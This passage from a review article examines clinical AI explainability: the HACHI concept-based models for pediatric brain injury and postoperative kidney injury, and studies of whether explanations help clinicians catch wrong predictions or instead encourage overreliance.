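In round 4, the team gave the two campuses equal weight in training. Mission Bay's AUROC rose to 0.86 and Oakland's stayed at 0.93. The coefficient for loss of consciousness fell from 4.34 to 1.58, so it now multiplies the odds of brain injury by about 5 instead of about 77. The final list includes "head trauma", even though all the children were selected for a possible head injury. The agent's answers showed that about 5% had no reliable history of head injury, for example because nobody saw what happened. The concept's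 coefficient is only 0.08, so it hardly affects anyone's score.

PECARN scored 0.75 on the same notes. At a cut-off chosen to detect about 90% of brain injuries, the final HACHI model would flag 19 of every 100 uninjured children, while PECARN would flag 44. But HACHI would miss 9 of every 100 injured children and PECARN would miss 6, and PECARN is meant mainly to avoid missing any. In this comparison, a language model filled in PECARN's items from the notes, whereas doctors normally use the rule while examining the child. These results are promising, but they don't show that HACHI can safely replace PECARN.

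### Kidney injury after surgery

The kidney team had one anesthesiologist, a data analyst and two data scientists. They used the notes that anesthesiologists wrote before surgery for 800 patients who developed acute kidney injury within seven days and 800 who didn't. They identified the injuries from creatinine measurements, not from a doctor's diagnosis or a billing code. About three-quarters of the injuries were in the mildest stage.

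| Model | AUROC, January 2016 to March 2024 | AUROC, April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Kheterpal score, an existing risk index | 0.64–0.66 | 0.67 |
| List of risk factors written once by an AI tool | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The round 1 concepts were all about the patient's health, such as diabetes, swelling and a fast heart rate. The reviewers noticed that none described the operation, which often matters more. The agent had left it out because its instructions covered only patient characteristics. For round 2, the team asked for surgical factors and more specific concepts, and the anesthesiologist supplied examples such as the length of the operation and whether the patient was coming from intensive care. The new list included exploratory laparotomy, an operation that opens the abdomen to look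 for a problem, and minimally invasive surgery, which lowered the risk.

In round 2 the reviewers objected to vague wording. Two clinicians could easily disagree about whether an operation is "high-risk", and the same patient would then get two different scores. The team required examples in every question, so the question about high-risk operations now asked about "major or high-risk" surgery, with major abdominal surgery or an expected blood loss above 500 mL as examples. They also asked the agent to consider medications, though no concept in the final list is mainly about a drug.

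Feng and colleagues suggest that the clearer questions made the answers more consistent and so raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73. Results on the later patients don't support this, since the round 3 model did no better on them than the round 2 model. A direct test would have two clinicians answer the questions for the same patients. Some definitions are still loose. The obesity question counts "overweight status", and the fast heart rate question counts palpitations, which patients can feel at a normal heart rate.

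Even the final model is a weak screening tool. At the cut-off that catches 92% of kidney injuries, it also flags 69% of patients who won't have one.

### Faults in the concepts and faults in performance

A clinician could spot some of these faults by reading the list of concepts, without seeing any patient data. These included the concept "note mentions Glasgow Coma Scale", the missing surgical factors and the vague definitions. A clinician could also spot the reversed coefficient once the display showed its sign.

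"Brain bleed" was harder to catch because a bleed is an excellent medical reason to predict a brain injury. A reviewer would notice the fault only by asking how the doctor could know about the bleed before the scan. Reading the list could raise that suspicion, but the team needed the records to confirm it, find both sources of the leak and decide which patients to remove.

The team found the difference between campuses by splitting the results by campus. It was not visible in the concepts, since loss of consciousness is a sensible predictor that PECARN also uses. The overall AUROC of 0.90 looked fine too, because only a quarter of the patients came from Mission Bay. A model could have a similar gap between toddlers and teenagers that would appear only when someone split the results by age.

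A hospital therefore needs both kinds of review. Feng and colleagues used the faults they found to write a checklist for other teams. It covers the data, the concepts, the outcome and the evaluation.

Reviewers may not mention a fault even when it is visible. In round 1 of the brain-injury project, being free of seizures raised the predicted risk by 1.10. In round 1 of the kidney project, a low hematocrit (a sign of anemia) lowered the predicted risk by 1.01, although doctors generally regard anemia before surgery as a risk factor. Both effects seem to go in the wrong direction, but the published summary of the reviewers' feedback for those rounds mentions neither. Later rounds dropped both concepts.

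### What the sign rule did to the evidence

The sign rule in round 3 made the concept list more sensible but less informative. Before the rule, plausible coefficient signs were some evidence that the model had learned real medicine, because five random signs would all match expectations only about 3% of the time. With the rule, the signs always match expectations, regardless of what the model has learned. The round 3 model's signs were all plausible, but it still performed poorly at Mission Bay.

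The rule can also hide a problem that needs investigation. *Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality*, by Elshawi and Al-Mallah (2022), describes a well-known model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Hospitals had given these patients extra care, so fewer of them died. A sign rule would have kept asthma off the list, and the developers might never have learned that treatment was distorting their data. In the brain-injury project, the rule likewise removed the reversed coefficient without establishing its cause.

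If developers record every concept that the rule rejects, they can keep the rule's benefit and still see the warnings. Clinicians can then review the rejected concepts that would have improved the AUROC most. Before seeing the results, clinicians should also write down the signs they expect, since in HACHI a language model supplied the expectations.

### How much did the reviewers contribute?

The individual faults that reviewers found are the strongest argument for clinical review. The doctors and data scientists noticed that the model was using scan results, traced the leak and removed it. The correction was worthwhile even though it lowered the AUROC.

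How much the reviews improved prediction is much less clear. On the cleaned data, the agent's unreviewed first attempt at the brain-injury model scored 0.88 and the final model 0.91. At the cut-off that catches about 90% of injuries, the share of uninjured children left unflagged rose from 48% to 81%. The preprint gives 95% intervals of 15% to 91% for the 48% figure and 55% to 88% for the 81% figure, so the true improvement could be much smaller. The preprint also gives a lower final AUROC for Mission Bay than the journal does (0.80 versus 0.86).

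The improvement was larger for kidney injury, but much of it probably came from fixing the original instructions. Someone who had asked for surgical factors at the start might have reached 0.70 in one round. The team also made three changes together before round 2, so it is unclear how much each one helped. Rounds 3 and 4 of the brain-injury model each followed a single change, but the agent's search is partly random and can find different concepts even when nothing has changed.

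Neither project had a comparison team, or an agent that ran for the same number of rounds without feedback. An AI tool called OpenEvidence wrote the one-off list of risk factors, which was meant to represent a clinician who makes suggestions once. Reviewers saw performance on held-out patients after each round and used it to decide what to change, which can make the final results look too good. The test on later kidney patients is the best protection against this, but the brain-injury model had no such test.

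*Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, by Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025), compares features produced with and without clinicians. They predicted whether prostate cancer would return within five years in 147 patients at Stanford. Features that oncologists had defined and extracted by hand over a year gave an AUROC of 0.771. Features from a language model guided by clinicians gave 0.732, and those from a group of AI agents working without guidance gave 0.761.

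This result is weak evidence that the clinicians added little, because only 11 patients had a recurrence. Each of them accounts for one-eleventh of the AUROC, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change it by about 0.09, more than twice the largest difference between the three methods. The agents also worked with patients and an outcome that the study's clinicians had helped to define. Some of the most serious faults that HACHI's reviewers found were at the stage of defining patients and outcomes.

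It is also unclear how far HACHI's results depended on its two clinicians, who co-authored the paper. According to the preprint, a different team might have arrived at different concepts. Later work by the same group gives some idea of how much clinicians can disagree. In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (Vossler, Feng and colleagues, 2026), six reviewers rated 18 possible reasons for long hospital stays on a five-point scale. Pairs of reviewers gave the same rating 31.5% of the time and came within one point 72.6% of the time. Random ratings would come within one point 52% of the time. Judging why a patient stayed too long is more subjective than spotting a leaked scan result, but these figures are a good reason to have more than one clinician review each model.

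Because the data contain equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, a hospital has to recalibrate the model's scores with its own data. Feng and colleagues report that kidney injury follows 2% to 25% of operations. If the true rate is 10%, a patient whom the model puts at 50% has a risk of about 10%. Both models were built from past records at one institution, and UCSF says that tests in real clinical settings are still only planned.

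### Explanations built from a clinician's definitions

In CLEF (Concept-based Local Explanations with Feedback), clinicians help define the concepts before the software uses them. Elshawi and Al-Mallah designed it to explain predictions from an existing model, so the concepts don't determine the risk score as they do in HACHI. They tested it on a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) that predicts death within ten years of a treadmill test. The data covered 34,212 patients.

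A clinician starts by linking one recorded item to each concept, such as insulin use to diabetes. The software proposes further links, and the clinician accepts or rejects each one. The software gives priority to items that would help the explanation match the random forest and that resemble items the clinician has already accepted. To explain one patient's prediction, the software fits a small decision tree or a simple regression to 1,000 other patients, giving more weight to similar ones.

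No clinician took part in the main test. The software simulated clinician feedback by accepting every link on a list that Al-Mallah had compiled. CLEF then assigned concepts to patients with 98% accuracy, which is unsurprising because the feedback and the correct answers came from the same definitions. The small decision tree matched the random forest's predictions 88% of the time, so for about one patient in eight it explained a different prediction from the forest's.

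The definitions also show that a clinician's involvement doesn't guarantee a correct label. A concept counts as present if any one of its items is present, and the items for dyslipidemia (abnormal blood fats) include a body mass index above 30. The explanation would therefore list dyslipidemia for a patient with an index of 32 and normal blood fats. The same index also counts as "obesity/diabetes" and "cardiometabolic", so one measurement could produce three rows that look like separate reasons.

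Elshawi and Al-Mallah also tested whether people could use the concepts to find a fault. They altered the data so that diabetes and its treatments appeared to protect patients from death, and trained a second random forest on the result. Its accuracy on similarly altered test data was 93%, against 90% for the original, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the faulty model. Thirty postgraduate students looked at charts for both models, and 25 gave valid responses. All of them found the fault using CLEF's five concepts, compared with 80% using a display of nine separate measurements.

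The students had only basic medical knowledge, but the researchers had explained how each measurement should affect the risk. The planted fault was also easy to see in the concepts, because it reversed the effect of a familiar disease. The test didn't include a fault like the one at Mission Bay, where every concept looked right but the model worked poorly for one group of patients.

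## Ratings and interviews: what clinicians say about explanations

Elshawi and Al-Mallah planted a fault in a model and checked whether students could find it. Researchers who recruit clinicians usually set an easier task. They show a few explanations and ask the clinicians which they prefer, whether they understand them and how they would use them at work. Developers can use the answers to design a display, but the answers are much weaker evidence of whether a clinician would notice a wrong explanation.

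### Seven explanations of a psychosis prediction

Fong and colleagues developed CHiRPE, their system for predicting psychosis risk from interviews, using 943 transcripts from 581 people aged 12 to 30. It classified more than 90% of the test transcripts correctly. However, about 84% of all the transcripts came from people at high risk, so labelling every transcript high-risk would have been right about 84% of the time. One version of the model correctly identified 93% of the transcripts from high-risk people and 81% of those from healthy people.

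The researchers then asked 28 psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants to rate seven explanation formats from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable). The questionnaire asked them to think about whether they understood why CHiRPE had made its decision.

| Format | What the clinician sees | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Word plot | Bars for the most influential words | 2.18 |
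| Heatmap | Text with the influential words coloured | 2.50 |
| Symptom graph | One bar for each symptom domain | 3.71 |
| Single narrative | A short paragraph about one symptom, with a quote | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | Paragraphs about several symptoms | 4.21 |
| Selected sentences | The sentences that did most to raise the score | 4.25 |
| Symptom graph with single narrative | Both together | 4.32 |

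The experts disliked the two word-level displays, the word plot and the heatmap. All four formats that include sentences or narratives scored significantly higher than these two but didn't differ significantly from each other, so the symptom graph with a narrative did not clearly beat a few sentences picked out by the software. The symptom graph alone, the closest of the seven formats to an evidence trail, scored 3.71, and Fong and colleagues do not list it among the formats that significantly beat the word-level displays. The experts may have valued readable text more than grouping by concept.

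Five people also rated the formats from 1 to 7 on how well they matched a clinician's way of understanding symptoms. The graph with a narrative averaged 6.0 and the word plot 2.0. The sample is very small, and the ratings measure plausibility, so a misleading explanation could also score well.

The questionnaire's introduction may have raised all the ratings, because it described CHiRPE as more than 90% accurate and called this very exciting. It is less likely to explain the differences between formats, since every expert read the same introduction before rating all seven.

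In the written comments, one expert asked whether the system had received the full transcript or only a summary. The classifier receives only the rewritten summaries, so a clinician who checks an explanation against the patient's own words is using text that the classifier did not receive.

### Who writes the narrative

A second language model, Qwen3-4B, writes CHiRPE's narratives. The SHAP scores determine which symptom it describes. Qwen receives the symptom's name and an interview excerpt, with an instruction to rewrite the excerpt as a paragraph of at most three sentences describing that symptom. It provides a supporting quote in response to another prompt. Neither published prompt includes the SHAP scores, so Qwen writes a clinical summary of the excerpt without information about how strongly any part of it affected the prediction.

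If the prediction depended mainly on suspiciousness but a programming error selected the section on guilt, Qwen could still write a fluent paragraph about guilt with a genuine quote. An expert would have no reason to rate that narrative lower.

A single narrative would be an incomplete explanation even without such an error, because CHiRPE classifies each section of the interview separately and takes a majority vote. If 11 of 15 sections are classified as high risk, including the one on guilt, removing that section leaves 10 of 14 and the same result. The narrative about guilt may accurately describe the most influential section, but the person's classification doesn't depend on it.

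Fong and colleagues checked the narratives for factual consistency using software that looks for contradictions. It flagged 6.76% of statements as contradicted. If a narrative makes three statements and the errors are independent, about 19% of narratives would contain at least one contradiction. A clinician with the transcript could catch these contradictions. The researchers report no test of the narratives against the attributions, such as a removal test on the passage a narrative describes.

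### Preferences in other specialties

Clinicians' preferences varied much more in a smaller study of bowel and stomach images. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a nine-question survey of five experienced gastroenterologists. They gave their opinions of several explanations for a network that classifies images as normal or abnormal, and said which they would want to use. Ordinary heatmaps colour the important regions of an image, and concept heatmaps do this separately for "polyp" and "instrument". Concept scores show how each concept affects predictions for a group of images, and are calculated with the same basic method that Mincu and colleagues applied to hospital records.

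Of the five doctors, one preferred ordinary heatmaps, one preferred a chart of concepts, one would choose between ordinary and concept heatmaps depending on the task, one wanted several types together, and one wanted no explanations during procedures. Three of the five viewed the concept heatmaps negatively, and several worried that the extra information would interfere with clinical work. Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not fully ready for the clinic but can help developers.

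In the same study, three of the five doctors liked the concept scores, although the scores missed a fault in the network. The scores fitted medical expectations, indicating that polyps mattered to the network and instruments had no significant effect. The concept heatmaps suggested that instruments did matter, so the researchers pasted instrument tubes into images that had none. Accuracy fell from 94% to 78% on abnormal images and rose slightly on normal ones. Some of the pasted tubes may have hidden a polyp, but the network had probably learned to treat instruments as a sign that an image was normal.

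*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, of 39 nurses and physicians. It compared three types of explanation for a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. An attribution explanation scored the influence of each measurement. A counterfactual showed which measurements would have to change for the patient to leave the high-risk group. A rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient in that group. After seeing each explanation, the clinicians rated, from −2 to +2, how much they agreed that it had increased their trust in the prediction and their understanding of the model.

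Clinicians rated attributions highest, but the differences were small. The average rating for increased trust was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. When they rated each type overall at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. They agreed more about length, and 30 of the 39 wanted only the few most important features instead of a full list.

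Brown and colleagues also asked the clinicians to rank the five most important measurements for each patient and let them revise the ranking after each explanation. Attributions prompted the most changes, perhaps partly because they displayed more measurements on average (5.6, against 3.8 for the other two types). It is unclear whether the new rankings were better. All five patients were synthetic cases that an expert had judged to look high-risk, so the survey included no obvious false alarm that should have reduced clinicians' trust.

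In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies of how clinicians evaluate explanations of image models. The studies had a median of ten clinicians, and only six included concept-based explanations. Of the 33 studies that directly measured understanding, 25 found a positive effect, as did 24 of the 33 that directly measured trust. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions, and two of those found a benefit.

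In their review, Ud Din and colleagues are optimistic about concept-based explanations, but part of their evidence is weak. They write that the gastroenterologists in the study by Storås and colleagues explicitly preferred concept-based explanations to ordinary heatmaps, but the five doctors' choices were split and most of them disliked the concept heatmaps. The review also covers only images, so its results may not apply to lists of concepts drawn from notes.

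### When clinicians would open an explanation

Interviews can reveal whether a busy clinician would look at an explanation at all, which ratings miss. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers, to learn what an AI decision support tool should contain and what would stop clinicians from using it. Participants tried a prototype that showed three patients' risk of viral failure (when treatment no longer controls the virus) and listed the factors behind the risk.

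One participant quoted by Wu and colleagues would open the explanation only if the score conflicted with their own impression of the patient. If the two matched, the participant said, "I don't know that I would click to have a better explanation." Wu and colleagues describe this pattern as common but quote only this one account of it. They see the explanation as a way for clinicians to keep their authority when the software disagrees with them.

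Others wanted the factors to help them decide which problems to address. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, they would work on that first. Another imagined a 67% risk divided into 20% for drug use, 15% for missed medication and 15% for homelessness. Both treated each attribution as the share of risk that addressing the factor would remove, but an attribution describes the model's calculation, not the effect of changing the patient's circumstances. A display that gives weights without explaining them could lead staff to work on the wrong problem.

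The cardiovascular interviews suggest a similar reason for opening an explanation. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist about three explanations of the same prediction, that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen. The interviews covered how the explanations affected their understanding, trust and ability to act. Twelve of the 15 ranked a SHAP bar chart first. Several suggested showing the chart by default and opening a more detailed counterfactual when needed. One would add the counterfactual if the prediction "isn't immediately convincing".

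Participants found it reassuring when an explanation agreed with them, but they also wanted to learn something from it. Ten of the 15 praised the bar chart for matching their own clinical thinking, and one cardiologist said the top factor was what they "would have guessed at first glance". Ten participants also criticised the rule-based explanation, which named only two laboratory values, for adding too little to what they already knew.

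Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands to examine how each group decides what it needs to know about clinical AI software. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about how to act on an output in their normal work. This helps explain why many would not open a detailed explanation when they already knew what to do.

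### Errors that nobody looks up

Opening explanations only after a disagreement saves time, but it leaves out every case in which the clinician and the model make the same mistake. Suppose that both classify the same 1,000 patients as high or low risk, and each is wrong about 150. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong about roughly 22 patients. But they often rely on the same records, so an old misdiagnosis copied from note to note could mislead both. If they share 60 errors, they disagree about 180 patients, and the clinician opens only those 180 explanations. The clinician doesn't open the explanations for the 60 patients both misjudged, who account for 40% of the model's errors.

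Under this rule, doctors also miss faulty reasoning when the score looks reasonable. A doctor who agrees that the invented 74-year-old woman's risk is about 18% has no reason to open her evidence trail, and so never sees or reports that the model counted her husband's palliative care as hers.

Opening the explanation wouldn't always reveal an error that the clinician and the model share. If both rely on an old misdiagnosis, the explanation will list the clinician's own reason. Haas and colleagues cite earlier research on the risk that SHAP explanations create a false sense of understanding and reinforce confirmation bias. To counter this, a hospital could have a second clinician review a random sample of explanations, including cases where the first clinician and the model agreed. The reviewer should check the source passages and record a judgement before seeing the score.

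### What a high rating can establish

Ratings and interviews are a good way to find out what clinicians misunderstand in an explanation. Six of the 15 cardiovascular professionals read the counterfactual's three separate scenarios as a sequence over time, even after a short introduction. Seven were somewhat confused by SHAP values. In the HIV study, participants struggled with a timeline that numbered the visits instead of dating them, and one wanted to know when a patient's drug use had been recorded. Developers can fix all of these problems before a trial. An evidence trail should probably show a few concepts, each with a dated passage, and put the details one click away.

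In interviews, clinicians can also point out when an explanation has bad medical implications. One cardiologist warned that a counterfactual with higher hemoglobin might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. Recognising this took medical knowledge but did not require knowing how the model works.

But people can be wrong about how well they understand an explanation. In a study described by Ud Din and colleagues, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated their understanding of six types of AI output. In the HIV study, participants rated the prototype's trustworthiness at nearly 4 out of 5 on average, although the researchers had told them that the risk levels on the screen were illustrations and not the model's predictions for those patients. The score therefore reflects their impression of the design and the idea, and could not have depended on whether the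 predictions were right.

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten clinicians ten real cases each, with a model's prediction of whether the patient needed hospital care for COVID-19. The clinicians rated three types of explanation on whether they were easy to understand and helped with the decision, then said whether they agreed with the prediction. They preferred SHAP overall. They agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had deliberately chosen cases so that half of the predictions were wrong.

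The clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions, half of which were wrong. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. Two clinicians who described their thoughts aloud as they worked each agreed with nine of the ten predictions, including at least four of the five wrong ones. They spent an average of only 17 seconds on each SHAP explanation.

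These figures don't establish that the explanations caused the agreement. Nobody recorded the clinicians' decisions before they saw the model's output, and there was no control group without explanations. The wrong predictions were also for harder cases, and a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which may not always have been the best decision. The study does show that clinicians can find an explanation clear and helpful while accepting most of a model's errors.

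Researchers could test whether ratings depend on faithfulness by adding false explanations to an ordinary preference survey. For CHiRPE, they could shuffle the scores among the symptom domains, generate a new graph and narrative, and mix these with the real ones. If experts also rated the shuffled versions at about 4.3, a high rating would not indicate whether the model had used the symptoms shown.

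## Controlled experiments: do explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions?

Bergomi and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether explanations led clinicians to accept wrong predictions. A controlled experiment can test this by comparing people's decisions with and without an explanation.

Two rates matter most. The acceptance rate is the share of the model's correct predictions that people follow. The rejection rate is the share of its wrong predictions that they overrule, and a low one is a sign of overreliance. If people choose between two answers, these rates determine their overall accuracy:

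$$\text{accuracy} = q \times \text{acceptance rate} + (1-q) \times \text{rejection rate}$$

Here $q$ is the share of the model's predictions that are correct. Since $q$ is usually large, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by making them agree with the model more often.

### Lay people who could see or correct concepts

The largest test of concept bottleneck models as decision aids involved 705 lay people. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 of them whether emails were fraudulent and 342 which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items without feedback, two of which the model got wrong. The model used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. The researchers randomly assigned people to get no help, the prediction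 alone, the prediction with a fixed list of concepts, or the prediction with concepts they could change to see a new prediction.

With emails, accuracy was 76% without help, 81% with the prediction alone and 83% with either concept display. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three AI groups. But people with the fixed list rejected 68% of the wrong predictions, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.047). The acceptance rate for correct predictions works out at about 87% in both groups, so the list seems to have helped people reject wrong predictions without making them reject more correct ones.

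The fixed list had a different effect with birds. Most of the figures below come from Bogani and colleagues. Those marked "about" are calculated from the formula, and rounding could shift them by four or five points.

| Help with the bird photographs | Accuracy overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Prediction alone | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
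| Prediction and fixed concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Prediction and changeable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

People did better with the model when it was right, and apparently worse when it was wrong. None of the differences in the last column was significant, but the pattern fits overreliance. Most people know what a suspicious email looks like, so they could judge whether the listed concepts supported the prediction, but they knew much less about sparrows. Clinicians working in their own specialty are probably more like the email readers.

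People who could change concepts changed only 22% of the wrong ones in emails and 33% in birds, though they changed a smaller share of the correct ones (9% and 5%). About a third of them never changed anything. When Bogani and colleagues left these people out of the bird results, accuracy rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the prediction alone, and the rejection rate rose to 65%. The people who used the corrections may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference with emails.

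A smaller experiment used the card game Blackjack, with concepts such as the total of the player's cards. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) divided 104 lay people into eight groups. Showing concepts with the suggested move raised the share of best moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Letting players correct the concepts did not significantly increase it further. The results do not separate good suggestions from bad ones, so they don't show whether the concepts helped players reject the bad ones.

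### Dermatology clinicians who could correct concepts

Furby and colleagues also ran one of the few decision experiments that gave clinicians a concept display. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs of either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model provided a second opinion based on 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right about seven of the ten. All the clinicians could change the concepts, and half also saw heatmaps.

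The clinicians chose the right diagnosis 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the model. But every clinician saw the concepts, so the study can't show whether they would have done equally well with the prediction alone or with no model.

Clinicians agreed with the model's first prediction 77.5% of the time. If they were choosing between the same two diagnoses as the model, the published averages roughly imply that they accepted about 90% of its correct predictions and rejected about half of its wrong ones. The second figure comes from only 36 judgements (12 clinicians and three wrong predictions), but it suggests that a list of clinical concepts, even one that experts can edit, doesn't reliably alert clinicians to an error.

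Seven of the 12 clinicians made 93 changes to concepts in total. The changes generally maintained or improved the concepts' accuracy, but they mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues think the model weighted the concepts differently than a clinician would. The result fits the proof by Verghese and colleagues that correcting a concept does not necessarily help.

On photographs where clinicians changed a concept, they agreed with the model's first answer 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the other photographs. Furby and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, since 65.6% is close to the model's accuracy of 70%. But clinicians may have changed concepts mainly where they already disagreed with the diagnosis. The similar percentages also don't show that clinicians agreed with the correct predictions. If the model got seven of ten diagnoses right,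 a clinician could agree with seven, including all three wrong ones, and get only four right.

### Real and shuffled reasons for an insulin dose

Clinicians have also worked with lists of reasons that resemble an evidence trail. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. The model lists the ten items that most influenced the dose, such as yesterday's blood glucose before lunch, and whether each one raised or lowered the dose. Because these items are recorded measurements and not latents that need names, any lesson for concept lists is indirect.

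Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases three times, first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. Their average error, measured against the choices of three specialists, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The further reduction from adding the explanation was not significant, and only the four junior clinicians became significantly more accurate with AI help. Confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 and then 8.5. The order was always the same, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the same patients again, although the rounds were at least a week apart.

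In another test with ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with false ones by shuffling the items and their effects. Experts checked that none of the results made medical sense. The recommended doses still came from the model. The benefit of the AI shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. The content of the explanation therefore mattered, at least when it was obviously wrong.

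It is less clear how clinicians responded to the false reasons, because He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence. Clinicians may have believed the false reasons and chosen worse doses, or they may have noticed that the reasons made no medical sense, stopped trusting the model and abandoned good doses. These reactions call for different remedies. The test also left out false explanations that make medical sense, which are the most dangerous kind.

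The study's real explanations have a related weakness. Doctors had helped the researchers add rules that pushed the explanations toward accepted medical knowledge, and the share of items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the rules changed only the explanations, not the dosing model, so they could hide from the clinician that the model was using a glucose reading in a medically absurd way.

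### Averages that hide opposite reactions

Some clinicians do better with an explanation and others do worse. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The participants judged 65 images without AI, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model had matched to the new one, for example from a scan of a 30-week fetus.

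The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when participants saw the model's estimate. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3, which was not a significant improvement. But one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations were added, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from the explanations. In this study, participants who later called the explanations helpful had generally improved.

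Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They count reliance as appropriate if a person uses the model when its estimate is better than their own, or ignores it when it is worse. By this measure, reliance was appropriate 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant change. Using the model too little was a bigger problem than using it too much. The model's average error was 9.4 days, and most participants would have done better by copying its estimates.

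Many studies measure only the attitude. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them mainly by asking people about it. Of 53 studies that looked at explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported better interpretability and accuracy. Some of the displays increased mental effort or overreliance, a problem that came up in 22 studies.

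Other experiments with clinicians have also found little benefit from adding an explanation to a prediction. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

### Wrong diagnoses with convincing explanations

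*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., JAMA, 2023) is an influential early study of how clinicians respond to deliberately biased models. Hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of patients' respiratory failure with help from AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and heatmap explanations did not significantly reduce that drop. The heatmaps highlighted parts of an X-ray, so the result doesn't show how clinicians would respond to concept-level explanations of a biased model.

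A more recent study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), tested written explanations by giving 101 radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI. The language model GPT-4 gave the others either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than those with no AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the diagnosis alone.

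The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list of five, it counts only the top diagnosis.

| GPT-4's output | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone or nearly alone | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
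| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find errors. It did help compared with the list of five diagnoses, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often as when they saw the diagnosis alone. The gain over the diagnosis alone came from accepting more correct diagnoses. Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%). They may have recognised the correct diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the reasoning. The study had only 20 cases, so some subgroups include very few patients.

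The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the different prompts changed GPT-4's diagnoses. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave the diagnosis alone. When the researchers kept only cases where every version was right or every version was wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

### The defence of after-the-fact explanations

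*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) makes the opposing case that an explanation can help clinicians without reproducing the model's calculation. It defends post hoc explanations, which software produces after the fact for a model too complex to inspect. CAST's evidence trail is a post hoc explanation, but the concept list of a concept bottleneck model is not.

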